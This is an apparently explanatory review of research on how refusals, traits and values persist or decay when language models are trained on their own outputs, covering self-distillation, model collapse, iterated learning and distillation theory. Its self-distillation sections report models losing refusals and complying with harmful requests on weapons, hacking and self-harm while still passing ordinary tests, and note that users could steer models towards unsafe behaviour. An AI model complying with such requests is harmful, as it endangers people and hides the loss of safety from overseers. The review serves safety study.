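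Some of the measured bias may be a by-product of model collapse. By generation 10, one article was mostly the words "the president" repeated, yet the classifier still gave it a 58% chance of being right-leaning. Wang and colleagues argue that bias and collapse have separate causes, since the centrist slant grew while the text was still readable. They also found that changes in bias correlated with the weights of 3,243 of GPT-2's neurons, and changes in text quality correlated with the weights of 1,033. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the 364 or so expected by chance. That fits their view, but the correlations don't show that the neurons cause either problem.

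### Implanted traits and good ones

The evidence on the seven traits comes from small experiments. Twelve questions per trait cannot cover all the ways a trait might appear, and a single model did all the scoring. Roe and colleagues thought pessimism about Nvidia was unlikely to survive many cycles, so their questions and judge measured general caution instead. The training sets ranged from a few dozen examples to about a thousand, and all the models came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The chat questions were single messages rather than conversations.

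A real pipeline would mix in human text and filter out extreme answers, which should make accidental growth even rarer. But *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a different loop, in which models that initially refused harmful requests became steadily less safe as they trained on their own outputs.

The results are reassuring about bad traits, but they aren't evidence that good ones last. Roe and colleagues followed traits they had added by fine-tuning, and many decayed. If a developer adds honesty or a habit of refusing in the same way, and later models restart from weights that lack it, the same lossy copying could weaken it too. None of these experiments measured whether the original models' own refusals or honesty survived the training.

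## Self-distillation with a harmless cue

The experiments on seven traits left open whether a model's refusals survive training on its own answers. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Federico Di Gennaro and Fanny Yang, describes a training loop in which they are lost. The researchers took two chat models that gave safe answers to 20 harmful requests. They trained each model to match what it would have said if the request had come with a remark such as "Excellent", and after every update the updated model became the teacher for the next update. They call the resulting loss of refusals *progressive misalignment*.

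The models were Qwen3 14B and Microsoft's Phi-4 14B. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol wrote the 20 requests, which covered weapons, violence, crime, hacking and self-harm. Qwen3 flatly refused 19 of them. Phi-4 more often changed the subject. Its answers to all six requests about crime and hacking began with an offer of help ("I can") and then gave lawful or protective advice.

### One update, step by step

In the off-policy version, an update works like this:

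1. Take one of the 20 requests and add the cue "Excellent". The model writes an answer, which is safe at first.
2. At each token of the answer, record the model's next-token probabilities with the cue present. These are the teacher's probabilities.
3. Remove the cue and compute the same model's probabilities along the same answer. These are the student's.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.
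5. Go on to the next request, with the updated model as both teacher and student.

In the on-policy version, the model answers without the cue, which then follows the answer like a user's reaction. The teacher is the same model, rescoring the answer with that reaction in view. The two losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{off}}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f)}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

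$$\mathcal L_{\text{on}}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the request, $f$ the cue, $y$ the answer and $\pi_\theta$ the current model. The bar marks the teacher's probabilities, which the optimizer treats as fixed during the update so that only the student moves.

One pass through the requests takes 20 updates. The loop is therefore a continued chain in which each generation differs from the last by one update on one answer.

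### Compliance with harmful requests

Off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance with the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench from 26% to 94% on Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% on Qwen3. "I like Owls", which is unrelated to the requests, raised compliance to as much as 89% on Phi-4. On-policy training had a smaller effect, with compliance reaching between 47% and 57% with "Excellent" and 73% on Qwen3 with "I like Owls". A control cue, "Do not help with my request", left the models about as safe as before or made them safer.

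The SORRY-Bench judge decides only whether a model complied. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests on which a judge scores how harmful each answer is. The two measures sometimes differed widely. One Qwen3 model complied with 71.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests but scored only 17.9% on StrongREJECT, up from 10.6% for the original model. Some compliant answers are useless to anyone who wants to do harm. In one published example, Qwen3 answered a request about killing a wild animal with a heroic fantasy involving swords and longbows. But the worst models did badly on both measures.

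### The worst point on the path

All these figures are peaks. If the loop runs long enough, the models write nonsense, for example by echoing the cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saved versions of the models during training and discarded any that gave broken answers more than 5% of the time. They tested the rest on validation questions and reported the version with the highest combined unsafe score. With "Excellent", the off-policy peak came after 80 updates on Phi-4 and 120 on Qwen3, and the on-policy peak came after 600 on Phi-4 and 1,000 on Qwen3.

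The 94% and 97% therefore show how unsafe the loop can make a model that still writes coherently. A developer would probably get a safer model by stopping earlier, but would get a broken one by stopping much later. The same selection rule makes the result for the control cue more convincing, because even the least safe version was at least roughly as safe as the original.

The misaligned models did as well as the originals on grade-school mathematics and on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions such as a word limit. A developer relying on ordinary tests like these would have seen no reason to stop.

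### A user who praises refusals

A fixed cue is artificial feedback, so the researchers also tried a simulated user, played by Qwen3 8B, with either an enthusiastic or a practical personality. In the on-policy version, the user read each answer and then praised it. Early on, that meant praising refusals ("I appreciate the clear and firm response"), but Qwen3 14B's compliance on SORRY-Bench still rose from 31% to as much as 55%.

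In the off-policy version, before the model answered, the user described how they liked explanations to be presented. Compliance rose to as much as 64%.

This doesn't mean that praising refusals teaches a model to comply. The on-policy user had instructions to react positively to every answer, so it also praised harmful ones once they appeared. The off-policy user welcomed refusals but said it preferred clear explanations, which may have nudged the model towards giving them. A user who praised only refusals would test this better.

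### Harmless training requests

Mixing harmless requests into the training set gave only limited protection. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with "Excellent" on 20 requests, some of which were random harmless ones, such as how many days are in a leap year.

| Harmful requests among the 20 | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
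| Original model | 31.1% | 31.1% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| 15 | 88.3% | 48.6% | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| 10 | 83.6% | 48.1% | 93.5% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 71.7% | 14.0% | 89.6% | 74.9% |

Each figure comes from one trained model. Qwen3 became safer when trained on-policy with five harmful requests, but compliance rose in every other case. Phi-4's on-policy figures are even higher than with 20 harmful requests, probably because these runs used a higher learning rate or lasted longer. On-policy training is therefore not reliably milder.

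Training on only harmless requests caused progressive misalignment when the requests were specially selected, though random ones did not cause it in preliminary runs. To select the requests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated how far training on each one would push the model towards unsafe answers, and used those with the highest estimates. Compliance reached 83% on Qwen3 and 70% on Phi-4 with off-policy training, and 53% and 70% with on-policy training.

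StrongREJECT scores rose much less, to 24% at most, and Qwen3's on-policy score didn't rise significantly. A developer is also unlikely to pick such requests by accident. The result shows that harmless requests and safe initial answers don't guarantee a safe outcome, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training data would cause the problem.

The difference between random and selected requests may also be less clear than it looks. As a possible safeguard, the researchers trained models on the 20 harmless requests with the *lowest* estimates. Qwen3 became slightly safer, with compliance of 28% off-policy and 23% on-policy, but Phi-4's compliance rose to 55% off-policy and 47% on-policy. If training on the requests that looked safest could make Phi-4 more compliant, training on random ones might too, given enough updates. The paper gives no figures for the preliminary runs, so it is hard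 to tell how thoroughly those runs ruled this out.

### Larger models lost more

Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the off-policy experiment with "Excellent" on six sizes of Qwen3. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, became slightly safer. The increase in unsafe answers grew with size, and the 32-billion-parameter model's scores rose by 64 points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT.

Part of this pattern arises because the smaller models already complied more often, which left less room for an increase. On SORRY-Bench, the trend did not continue past 14B. Compliance rose by 66 points in the 14B model and by about the same amount in the 32B model, and both ended close to the maximum.

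The researchers suggest that larger models react more strongly to a cue, which gives the student more to learn. They rely on Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026). *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* used self-distillation to teach models programming, and its advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning was small in small models and grew with model size. But the cues in that experiment were error messages and worked solutions, which a stronger model can use to find its mistake. "Excellent" contains no such information, so testing the explanation requires measuring directly how much the cue shifts the probabilities in models of each size.

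### A small shift that each update feeds back

Abdel Sadek and colleagues hypothesize that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, and that the loop amplifies this change because each student becomes the next teacher.

Two controls suggest that the loop matters. Ordinary SFT on the first teacher's 20 safe answers slightly lowered compliance, which fits the earlier finding that Llama lost little safety when it trained on its own answers. Distillation from a teacher frozen at the original weights didn't raise compliance either. But that control also kept the same 20 answers throughout, so it doesn't show whether the damage comes from updating the teacher's probabilities or from training on newly written answers.

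An idealized account of cues shows how a tiny shift could grow. According to Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, one can think of the model as treating a user's message as evidence about the answer:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x,f)\ \propto\ \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;p(f\mid x,y)$$

Here $p(f\mid x,y)$ is the chance that a user who receives answer $y$ would write $f$. Suppose people are 5% more likely to write "Excellent" after getting help than after a refusal. The cue then multiplies the odds of a helpful answer by 1.05. If the model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, a student that fully matched a frozen teacher would stop at 1.05%. If the student became the new teacher after each round, the odds would keep multiplying, and compliance would pass 50% after about 95 rounds. A single weight update moves the student only part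 of the way to the teacher, so compliance may not rise at this rate in actual training. DPO on a continued chain can compound a trait similarly.

*Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this kind of growth with the same off-policy loss. The researchers trained a prompt's effect into a model's weights, added the prompt again and repeated the process, and the prompt's influence grew beyond its original strength.

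Compounding alone doesn't explain progressive misalignment, though. It should strengthen whatever effect the cue has at the start, but the original models complied no more often when the prompt included "Excellent" or "I like Owls" than when it didn't, and sometimes less often. There is also no obvious reason why a remark about owls would push a model towards helping rather than refusing.

A safer teacher can still make its student less safe for a while. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that a teacher can be better than its student on average while a step towards it makes the student worse. For example, suppose a model responds to a harmful request in one of three ways:

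| | Stock refusal | Safe change of subject | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, without the cue | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Teacher, with the cue | 60% | 38.1% | 1.9% |

The teacher is slightly safer, but the student mainly has to learn to give fewer stock refusals. If training adjusts the scores of the three responses directly, a small step on either loss moves probability from stock refusals to both of the other responses, so harmful answers become more common at first. Further training with a frozen teacher would bring them down to 1.9%. But if the teacher changes after every step, the target changes too, and harmful answers are not guaranteed to become rarer again. It is unknown whether this happened in Phi-4 or Qwen3.

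The evidence about the first tokens is weaker than the evidence about the loop. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original Qwen3 and its successors at each position in their answers. The divergence grew over training and was concentrated in the first few tokens, as expected if alignment is shallow. But refusals and compliant answers differ most in how they begin, so almost any process that turned one into the other would produce this pattern. A stronger test would be to hold the probabilities of the opening tokens fixed during training and check whether the models stayed safe.

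In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) also found changes concentrated near the point where a model commits to complying or not. However, they used a frozen teacher with a safety prompt, and their models became safer.

### Teachers that move too fast

Other experiments confirm that self-distillation becomes unstable when the teacher is the current student. On programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues reached 36.1% accuracy with such a teacher before training broke down, and 48.8% with a frozen one. In *Vision-OPD* (2026), which trained models to see fine details in images, accuracy fell to nearly zero. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) gives much the same explanation as Abdel Sadek and colleagues: small random changes in token probabilities are "rapidly amplified" by the feedback loop.

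The usual remedy is a teacher that follows the student slowly, as a running average of the student's past weights. Hübotter and colleagues reached 49.3% this way. But a slower teacher may only postpone the problem. In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions. When they copied the student into the teacher after every update, answers grew past 8,000 tokens by the tenth update. In runs of 100 updates, copying it every 50 updates gave the best results of any schedule, but in a longer run the model collapsed at update 189. They suspect that they had copied the student while it was drifting, and that the teacher then reinforced the drift.

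None of these experiments measured refusals. They help explain why the loop ends in nonsense, but not why it first produces fluent, harmful answers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested only a teacher that changes after every update and one that never changes, so developers who use a running average can't tell from these results how much protection it gives.

### Self-distillation on real conversations

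Kleine Buening and colleagues found modest benefits from self-distillation on about 14,000 real conversations between people and older OpenAI models. They used each user's next message as the cue. For example, if a user had asked for a yes or no and then complained about getting a full sentence, training made the extra words less likely. They made two passes over the data.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its IFEval score rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, stayed the same. The two Olmo 3 models gained even less, but Qwen3-4B gained eight points on AlpacaEval.

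Abdel Sadek and colleagues read this as a sign that self-distillation does little to improve alignment, and ask whether it is inherently more likely to do harm than good. The comparison is weak evidence for that. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiment, "alignment" mostly meant giving answers that people prefer and following instructions. They did not test for refusals or harmful answers, so their models could have become safer or less safe undetected. The models that Abdel Sadek and colleagues had made unsafe also kept their IFEval scores.

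The answer probably depends on the method. Africa and Mani's *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested seven ways of training a model to answer consistently across related inputs or repeated samples, using 108 models that already had some form of misalignment. The outcomes varied considerably.

Real conversations would probably do less damage than a fixed cue. The messages differ from one another, so their side effects on refusals may partly cancel, whereas a fixed cue can push the model in the same direction at every update. The answers in the training data also came from older models and never changed, so the student didn't train on its own changing output. The teacher did change along with the student, over roughly 3,000 updates, and general abilities held up.

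Kleine Buening and colleagues found almost no training signal when a user's next message had nothing to do with the answer, such as a multiplication question after a draft email. This is hard to reconcile with the effect of "I like Owls". A very weak signal might add up over dozens of updates with the same cue, but neither experiment measured this.

A consistent user can change a model quickly. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-4B learned from a simulated user who liked short, casual, simple summaries. After 200 messages, a judge preferred its summaries to the original model's more than 95% of the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could use this training to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, because the method doesn't distinguish well-meant messages from hostile ones.

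## Model collapse and the mathematics of long chains

Running a chain for dozens of generations is expensive, so researchers have also tried to predict the outcome of long chains mathematically. The best-known result concerns knowledge and variety, not safety. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) described *model collapse*, in which models trained on their predecessors' outputs first lose the rare parts of the original data and later produce text that hardly resembles it.

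Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it write continuations of passages from them. They trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting real articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When every round included a random 10% of the original articles, the models got only slightly worse.

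### Why rare events vanish first

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error: each model learns from a finite sample, it may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit. The finite sample is enough to cause collapse. Suppose every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, and every dataset consists of 1,000 answers from the previous model. The chance that a behaviour has disappeared then depends on how common it was at first:

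| Original frequency | Missing from the first dataset | Missing by the tenth dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 84% |
| 1% | 0.004% | 18% |
| 10% | practically never | less than one in a million |

A behaviour that is missing from one dataset can't return, because the next model never sees it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proved that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text. A behaviour with ten times as many examples should therefore last about ten times as long.

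### Keeping the original data

The loss depends on discarding old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained chains of small language models from scratch on children's stories, either replacing the data in each round or adding new data to all the earlier data. The models' errors on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

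Accumulation also gives each model more data to train on, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control that replaced the old data with equally large, entirely synthetic datasets. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping the original stories protected the models even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not people, had written them.

For linear regression, the difference has an exact form. The expected error of generation $n$ is

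$$E_n^{\text{replace}}=c\,n,\qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}}=c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\le c\,\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

where $c$ depends on the noise, the number of variables and the sample size. After ten generations the error is $10c$ with replacement and about $1.55c$ with accumulation, and accumulation can never take it above $1.65c$. The reason is that the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ to the squared error.

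Even with accumulation, image models trained on photographs of faces slowly got worse. Their output kept broad features but lost details such as glasses.

### Collapse research in 2025 and 2026

Later theory has narrowed the disagreement. *When Models Don’t Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also proves that some such assumptions are necessary. Without them, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast, even with all the original data still in the training set.

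*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other’s Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) reviews what developers have published about training Llama, GPT and Phi. It concludes that developers typically reuse part of their old data and add new web text, which now comes from many different models. In the paper's theory and experiments, models trained on one another's outputs learned concepts missing from their own data but also became more alike.

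Some reports of very fast collapse may reflect a software setting. In the work by Liu and Han discussed earlier, seven models quickly became repetitive when all prompts shared one reused random seed. When each prompt had its own seed, all seven kept at least 98% of their four-word phrases distinct for three generations. Even with separate seeds, however, three of the eight models tested became incoherent within three generations, while their diversity scores stayed high.

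Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured how much new human text a chain needs to retain rare words. Simple word-prediction models trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* kept 20% of its rare words after 12 generations of training on their own output. With 10% human text in every round they kept 49%, and with 30% they kept 75%. Predictions based on random sampling alone matched these losses to within three percentage points.

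It did not predict the results for OPT-125m in a restarted chain. By the tenth generation, that chain still had 59% of its rare words, not the predicted 33%. Le's explanation is that the pretrained weights, restored at every generation, put back words that the data had lost.

Le also compared restarted and continued chains. On recent research abstracts, with 30% human text in each round, the continued chain became worse at predicting rare words than the restarted one. On facts about fictional people, which the original weights could not contain, the continued chain answered 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 19% for the restarted chain. If refusals behave the same way, restarting helps preserve refusals already in the original weights, while continuing helps preserve those learned along the chain.

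### Refusals as rare events

Refusals can be rare in training data, so model collapse might remove them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the model refuses 98% of harmful ones. A dataset of 1,000 answers then contains about one refusal on average, and more than a third of such datasets contain none.

A dataset without refusals usually lacks harmful requests too, so it doesn't directly teach the next model to comply. That model's response to a harmful request depends mostly on its starting weights.

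The result also changes if the developer specifically samples answers to harmful requests. Most of these answers are refusals, and sampling is likely to eliminate the 2% that are harmful. In the idealized model of Shumailov and colleagues, a chain eventually settles on a single behaviour, and the chance of each behaviour equals its original frequency. So 98% of such chains would end up always refusing and 2% always complying. Averaged over many chains, the refusal rate would stay at 98%.

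Sampling error therefore makes behaviour less varied, but it doesn't push values in any particular direction, and no general law makes them decay. A trend needs some other cause, such as imperfect learning, a bias in the model, or a rule for selecting data. Le found that OPT-125m kept 5% of its rare words when it trained only on the half of its samples to which it assigned the highest probability, compared with 57% when it trained on a random half. A filter that favours typical answers could similarly remove refusals if they are rare in the data.

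In safety training, the counterpart of keeping the original data is replay, which keeps refusals in the data. But neither Shumailov and colleagues nor Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested refusals or values. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), a review of the field, still lists whether traits survive repeated distillation as a question worth investigating. The owl chains, in which decay slowed over ten generations, are one of the few direct measurements.

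### Repeated learning and the prior

One possible cause of a trend is what the model already favours. Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), treat each model in a chain as a Bayesian learner. It starts with a *prior*, a probability $P_0(h)$ for every hypothesis $h$ about how to respond. It sees the previous model's data $d_{t-1}$, chooses the most probable hypothesis,

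$$h_t=\arg\max_{h\in H_{\text{eff}}}P(d_{t-1}\mid h)\,P_0(h)$$

and generates data from it for the next model. $H_{\text{eff}}$ is the set of hypotheses that survive some outside check, such as a human rating or a test of correctness.

If all generations share the same prior, the chain ends at a peak of that prior among the hypotheses that pass the check. The first model's data affects where the chain starts, but the prior acts again in every generation, so a slight initial preference can become a near certainty.

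This result depends on each learner choosing the *most probable* hypothesis. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes an older result that when learners instead sample hypotheses in proportion to their probability, the chain converges on the prior itself. For example, if the prior gives 60% to refusing a borderline request and 40% to answering it, a long chain of learners that sample would refuse in 60% of generations, while a chain of learners that always pick the most probable hypothesis would end up refusing every time. Always decoding the most probable token probably moves a chain towards the second case, as may have happened with GPT-2's political slant.

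Ren and colleagues tested the theory on a puzzle about which objects switch on a light. A model inferred a rule from examples and wrote new examples that fitted the rule. A fresh copy of the model then inferred a rule from those. To create a bias, they named one object "screen" and added a remark to the prompt about turning off the screen. Successive copies increasingly inferred that the screen did not switch on the light. This happened faster when the prompt's bias was stronger, and the models followed the bias more often when the examples gave weaker evidence against it.

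Checking the rules against the original examples helped. When one version of GPT-3.5 only imitated its predecessor, its final rules explained an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples. When an external program tested each rule and gave feedback, the average rose to 7.7.

They also applied the idea to a real training method, on-policy DPO, in which a judge ranked a Llama-2-7B model's own answers for helpfulness. The answers kept getting longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers limited the growth, but an instruction that was too strong made the model much less helpful.

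In these experiments, language models learned mainly from examples in their prompts. Guo and colleagues extend the approach to fine-tuning on ordinary text in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026) predicts that successive learners can settle on well-structured data instead of degrading, though only for simplified networks.

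For alignment, the theory implies that the starting model matters more than the first teacher. Repeated learning should strengthen refusals if the starting model strongly favours them and weaken them if it favours compliance.

### When the owner and the public both select

In practice, people also choose which outputs a later model learns from. Earlier work by Ferbach and colleagues considered a single group of selectors. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, consider two, the model's owner and the public, who may want different things. Their loop has four steps:

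1. The owner draws a pool of outputs and tends to select those with a high owner reward $r_O$.
2. The next model learns to reproduce the selected outputs exactly.
3. The public uses that model and tends to share outputs with a high public reward $r_P$.
4. The shared outputs join the dataset, and the loop starts again.

Both rewards stay fixed, and the original data's share of the total shrinks toward zero. The chain's end point depends on whether the same outputs earn the highest possible reward from both the owner and the public.

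| Favourite outputs | What survives |
|---|---|
| The same for both | The shared favourites |
| Different but overlapping | Only the outputs that are favourites of both |
| No overlap | The owner's favourites that the public likes best |

Suppose the owner is equally happy with a flat refusal or a safe alternative, and the public is equally happy with a safe alternative or a fully harmful answer. Only the safe alternative survives, because it is the only favourite they share. The flat refusal disappears along with the harmful answer, even though the owner liked it as much as the safe alternative. Variety is also lost when the owner and the public agree fully, because everything except their shared favourites disappears exponentially fast.

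Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two sides' favourites differ, no process of this type can simultaneously keep outputs that only one side favours, give both sides equal influence, and produce a result that doesn't depend on the first model.

The owner's advantage when there is no overlap seems to depend on the details of the loop. In the equations, each new model matches the owner's selection exactly, and the public's choices affect it only through the dataset. If every model instead trained on outputs that had passed both selections, each round with large pools would multiply an output's share by a factor proportional to $e^{r_O+r_P}$, so the outputs with the highest combined reward would survive. An output that scores 2 with each side would then beat one that scores 3 with the owner and 0 with the public, whereas under the theorem the second would win if it were the owner's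 only favourite. Applying the theorem to a real product therefore requires knowing how user feedback enters the training data.

### Discrimination and willingness to answer

Neither theory distinguishes a model that answers everything more readily from one that has become worse at recognizing harm. Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, do so with two rates. $R$ is the share of harmless requests that a model answers, and $S$ is the share of harmful requests that it refuses. From these they define

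$$K=\operatorname{logit}R+\operatorname{logit}S,\qquad B=\operatorname{logit}R-\operatorname{logit}S,\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

$K$ measures how strongly the model discriminates between harmless and harmful requests. The quantity $e^K$ is the odds that the model answers a harmless request divided by the odds that it answers a harmful one, so $K=0$ means it treats both alike. $B$ measures willingness to answer, and is positive if the model leans towards answering and negative if it leans towards refusing.

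The testable claim is that changing only a model's threshold for refusing changes $B$ and leaves $K$ about the same. This doesn't follow from the definitions, since any pair of rates strictly between 0 and 1 can be converted into $K$ and $B$. Yi and colleagues checked the claim with published data from two systems. As the threshold varied, $K$ averaged 3.47 (standard deviation 0.16) in a Llama 3 8B experiment and 4.23 (standard deviation 0.46) in a system built on GPT-4o-mini.

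The measure can be applied to Llama-3-8B in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's three-task experiment. This calculation combines one group's definitions with the other's measurements, and neither group made it. $S$ comes from the plainly worded harmful requests and $R$ from OR-Bench-Hard, whose harmless requests look suspicious.

| Llama-3-8B | $S$ | $R$ | $K$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the three tasks | 0.942 | 0.276 | 1.82 | −3.75 |
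| After the three tasks | 0.665 | 0.877 | 2.65 | 1.28 |

The odds of answering were about 6 times as high for harmless requests as for harmful ones before the tasks, and about 14 times as high afterwards. On these tests, the model became much more willing to answer without becoming worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. It was still less safe, because it answered a third of the harmful requests.

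But $R$ and $S$ come from different sets of prompts, and the choice of set can reverse the conclusion. The next table repeats the calculation with XSTest, whose harmless requests are easier to recognize. It uses averages over the three task orders used in the earlier comparison of replay methods, so its second row differs slightly from the result above.

| Llama-3-8B | $K$ with OR-Bench-Hard | $K$ with XSTest |
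|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.82 | 5.78 |
| Tasks only | 2.56 | 3.79 |
| Tasks and supplied responses | 3.19 | 5.51 |
| Tasks and original logits | 1.87 | 6.02 |

On XSTest, the tasks *reduced* Llama's measured discrimination between harmful and harmless requests. The original model already answered 95% of the harmless requests, so that rate had little room to rise, but refusals of harmful requests fell sharply. The measurements therefore don't show whether Llama lost some ability to recognize harm or only became more likely to answer requests in general.

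A few responses can also change $K$ considerably when a rate is close to 0 or 1. If a model answers six of 240 harmful requests instead of three, $K$ falls by about 0.7. A fair comparison would use harmless and harmful requests matched for topic and wording, with enough of each to measure rare failures.

### Many generations of distillation

Yi and colleagues then ask what happens to $K$ and $B$ when each student becomes the next teacher. They assume that the student already has some tendency to answer or refuse, and that distillation pulls it towards the teacher's response with strength $\gamma$. Let $a_n$ be the chance that generation $n$ answers a given type of request, and $s$ the student's chance before distillation. In terms of probabilities, the recursion is

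$$a_n=a_{n-1}u+(1-a_{n-1})v$$

where $u$ is the student's chance of answering when the teacher answers and $v$ its chance when the teacher refuses. They satisfy $\operatorname{logit}u=\operatorname{logit}s+2\gamma$ and $\operatorname{logit}v=\operatorname{logit}s-2\gamma$. For harmless requests $a_n$ is $R$, and for harmful ones it is $1-S$.

With *fixed initialization*, every student starts with the same $s$, as in a restarted chain. The chain then approaches a single endpoint regardless of the first teacher, and its distance from that endpoint is multiplied by $u-v$ in each generation.

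Suppose $\gamma=1$ and the first teacher answers only 2% of harmful requests. If every student would answer half of such requests before distillation, the rate rises to 13% in the first generation and 47% by the tenth, and approaches 50%. If every student would answer only 10%, the rate settles at 2.6%, which is safer than the students' starting point. As in the theory of Ren and colleagues, the starting model determines the outcome, and repeated distillation can strengthen its existing tendency. Stronger distillation moves the endpoint further in that direction, but the chain takes many more generations to reach it.

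The constant factor doesn't match the owl chains, whose proportional losses shrank over time. However, this theory assumes that students learn from their teachers' answers to the test questions, and the students in the owl chains learned from number sequences instead.

*Progressive initialization* describes a chain of shrinking models. Before distillation, each student has lost a share $\alpha$ of its teacher's $K$ and $B$. The outcome depends on whether that loss exceeds a critical value,

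$$\alpha_c=\frac{\tanh\gamma}{1+\tanh\gamma}$$

which is 0.43 for $\gamma=1$ and never exceeds one half. Above it, $K$ and $B$ both fade to zero, and the last models answer half of all requests regardless of harm. Below it, each type of request moves towards whichever response the first model gave more than half the time. A first model that answers most harmless requests and refuses most harmful ones leads to a stable chain that still tells them apart. One that refuses most requests of both types leads to models that refuse harmless and harmful requests equally often.

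The theory's prediction also depends on the choice of test. On OR-Bench-Hard, where the original Llama answered only 27.6% of harmless requests, the theory predicts that the chain will end up refusing nearly everything if little is lost at each step. It predicts that the chain will still be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones when the test is XSTest.

Yi and colleagues compared only the trade-off between $R$ and $S$ with data, so their predictions for many generations remain untested. One assumption in their recursion looks doubtful when the student starts out identical to its teacher ($\alpha=0$). In that case, the recursion predicts that a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests will produce a student that refuses 94%, and that later generations will approach 100%. With an ordinary distillation loss, however, an identical student already matches its teacher and has nothing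 to learn. Llama changed only slightly after training on its own answers, which is more consistent with this than with steady self-reinforcement. The recursion also has no term for an outside influence such as the cue "Excellent" in the self-distillation experiments.

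## Values inherited from base models and carried across releases

Researchers have much less evidence about how well values such as honesty and fairness survive repeated distillation and fine-tuning than about how well refusals do. This is partly because values are harder to measure. A judge can usually tell whether a model refused to explain how to build a bomb, but a question about immigration or ambition has no agreed answer.

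### How researchers measure a model's values

One way to measure models' values is to give them a questionnaire written for people. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models questions from the World Values Survey, which has about 95,000 respondents in its latest wave. They converted the answers into scores on ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. However, the scores depend on context, since adding a scenario about social norms to the prompt significantly changed eight of the ten.

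Other researchers let the model answer freely and have a second model classify its stance, or they give the model a decision to make. For example, an experimenter might ask it whether to invest in a company and change only the founder's university. A model could endorse equal treatment in a questionnaire and still favour Harvard graduates when it makes the decision.

A fourth method uses *reward models*, which score other models' answers during reinforcement learning. Developers make a reward model by training a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people or another model preferred. An experimenter can then see its score for any answer, including those a chat model would rarely write.

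### Reward models that keep their base model's leanings

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models trained on the same preference data can have different values if they are built on different base models. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest. One built on Llama by the same developer, with the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

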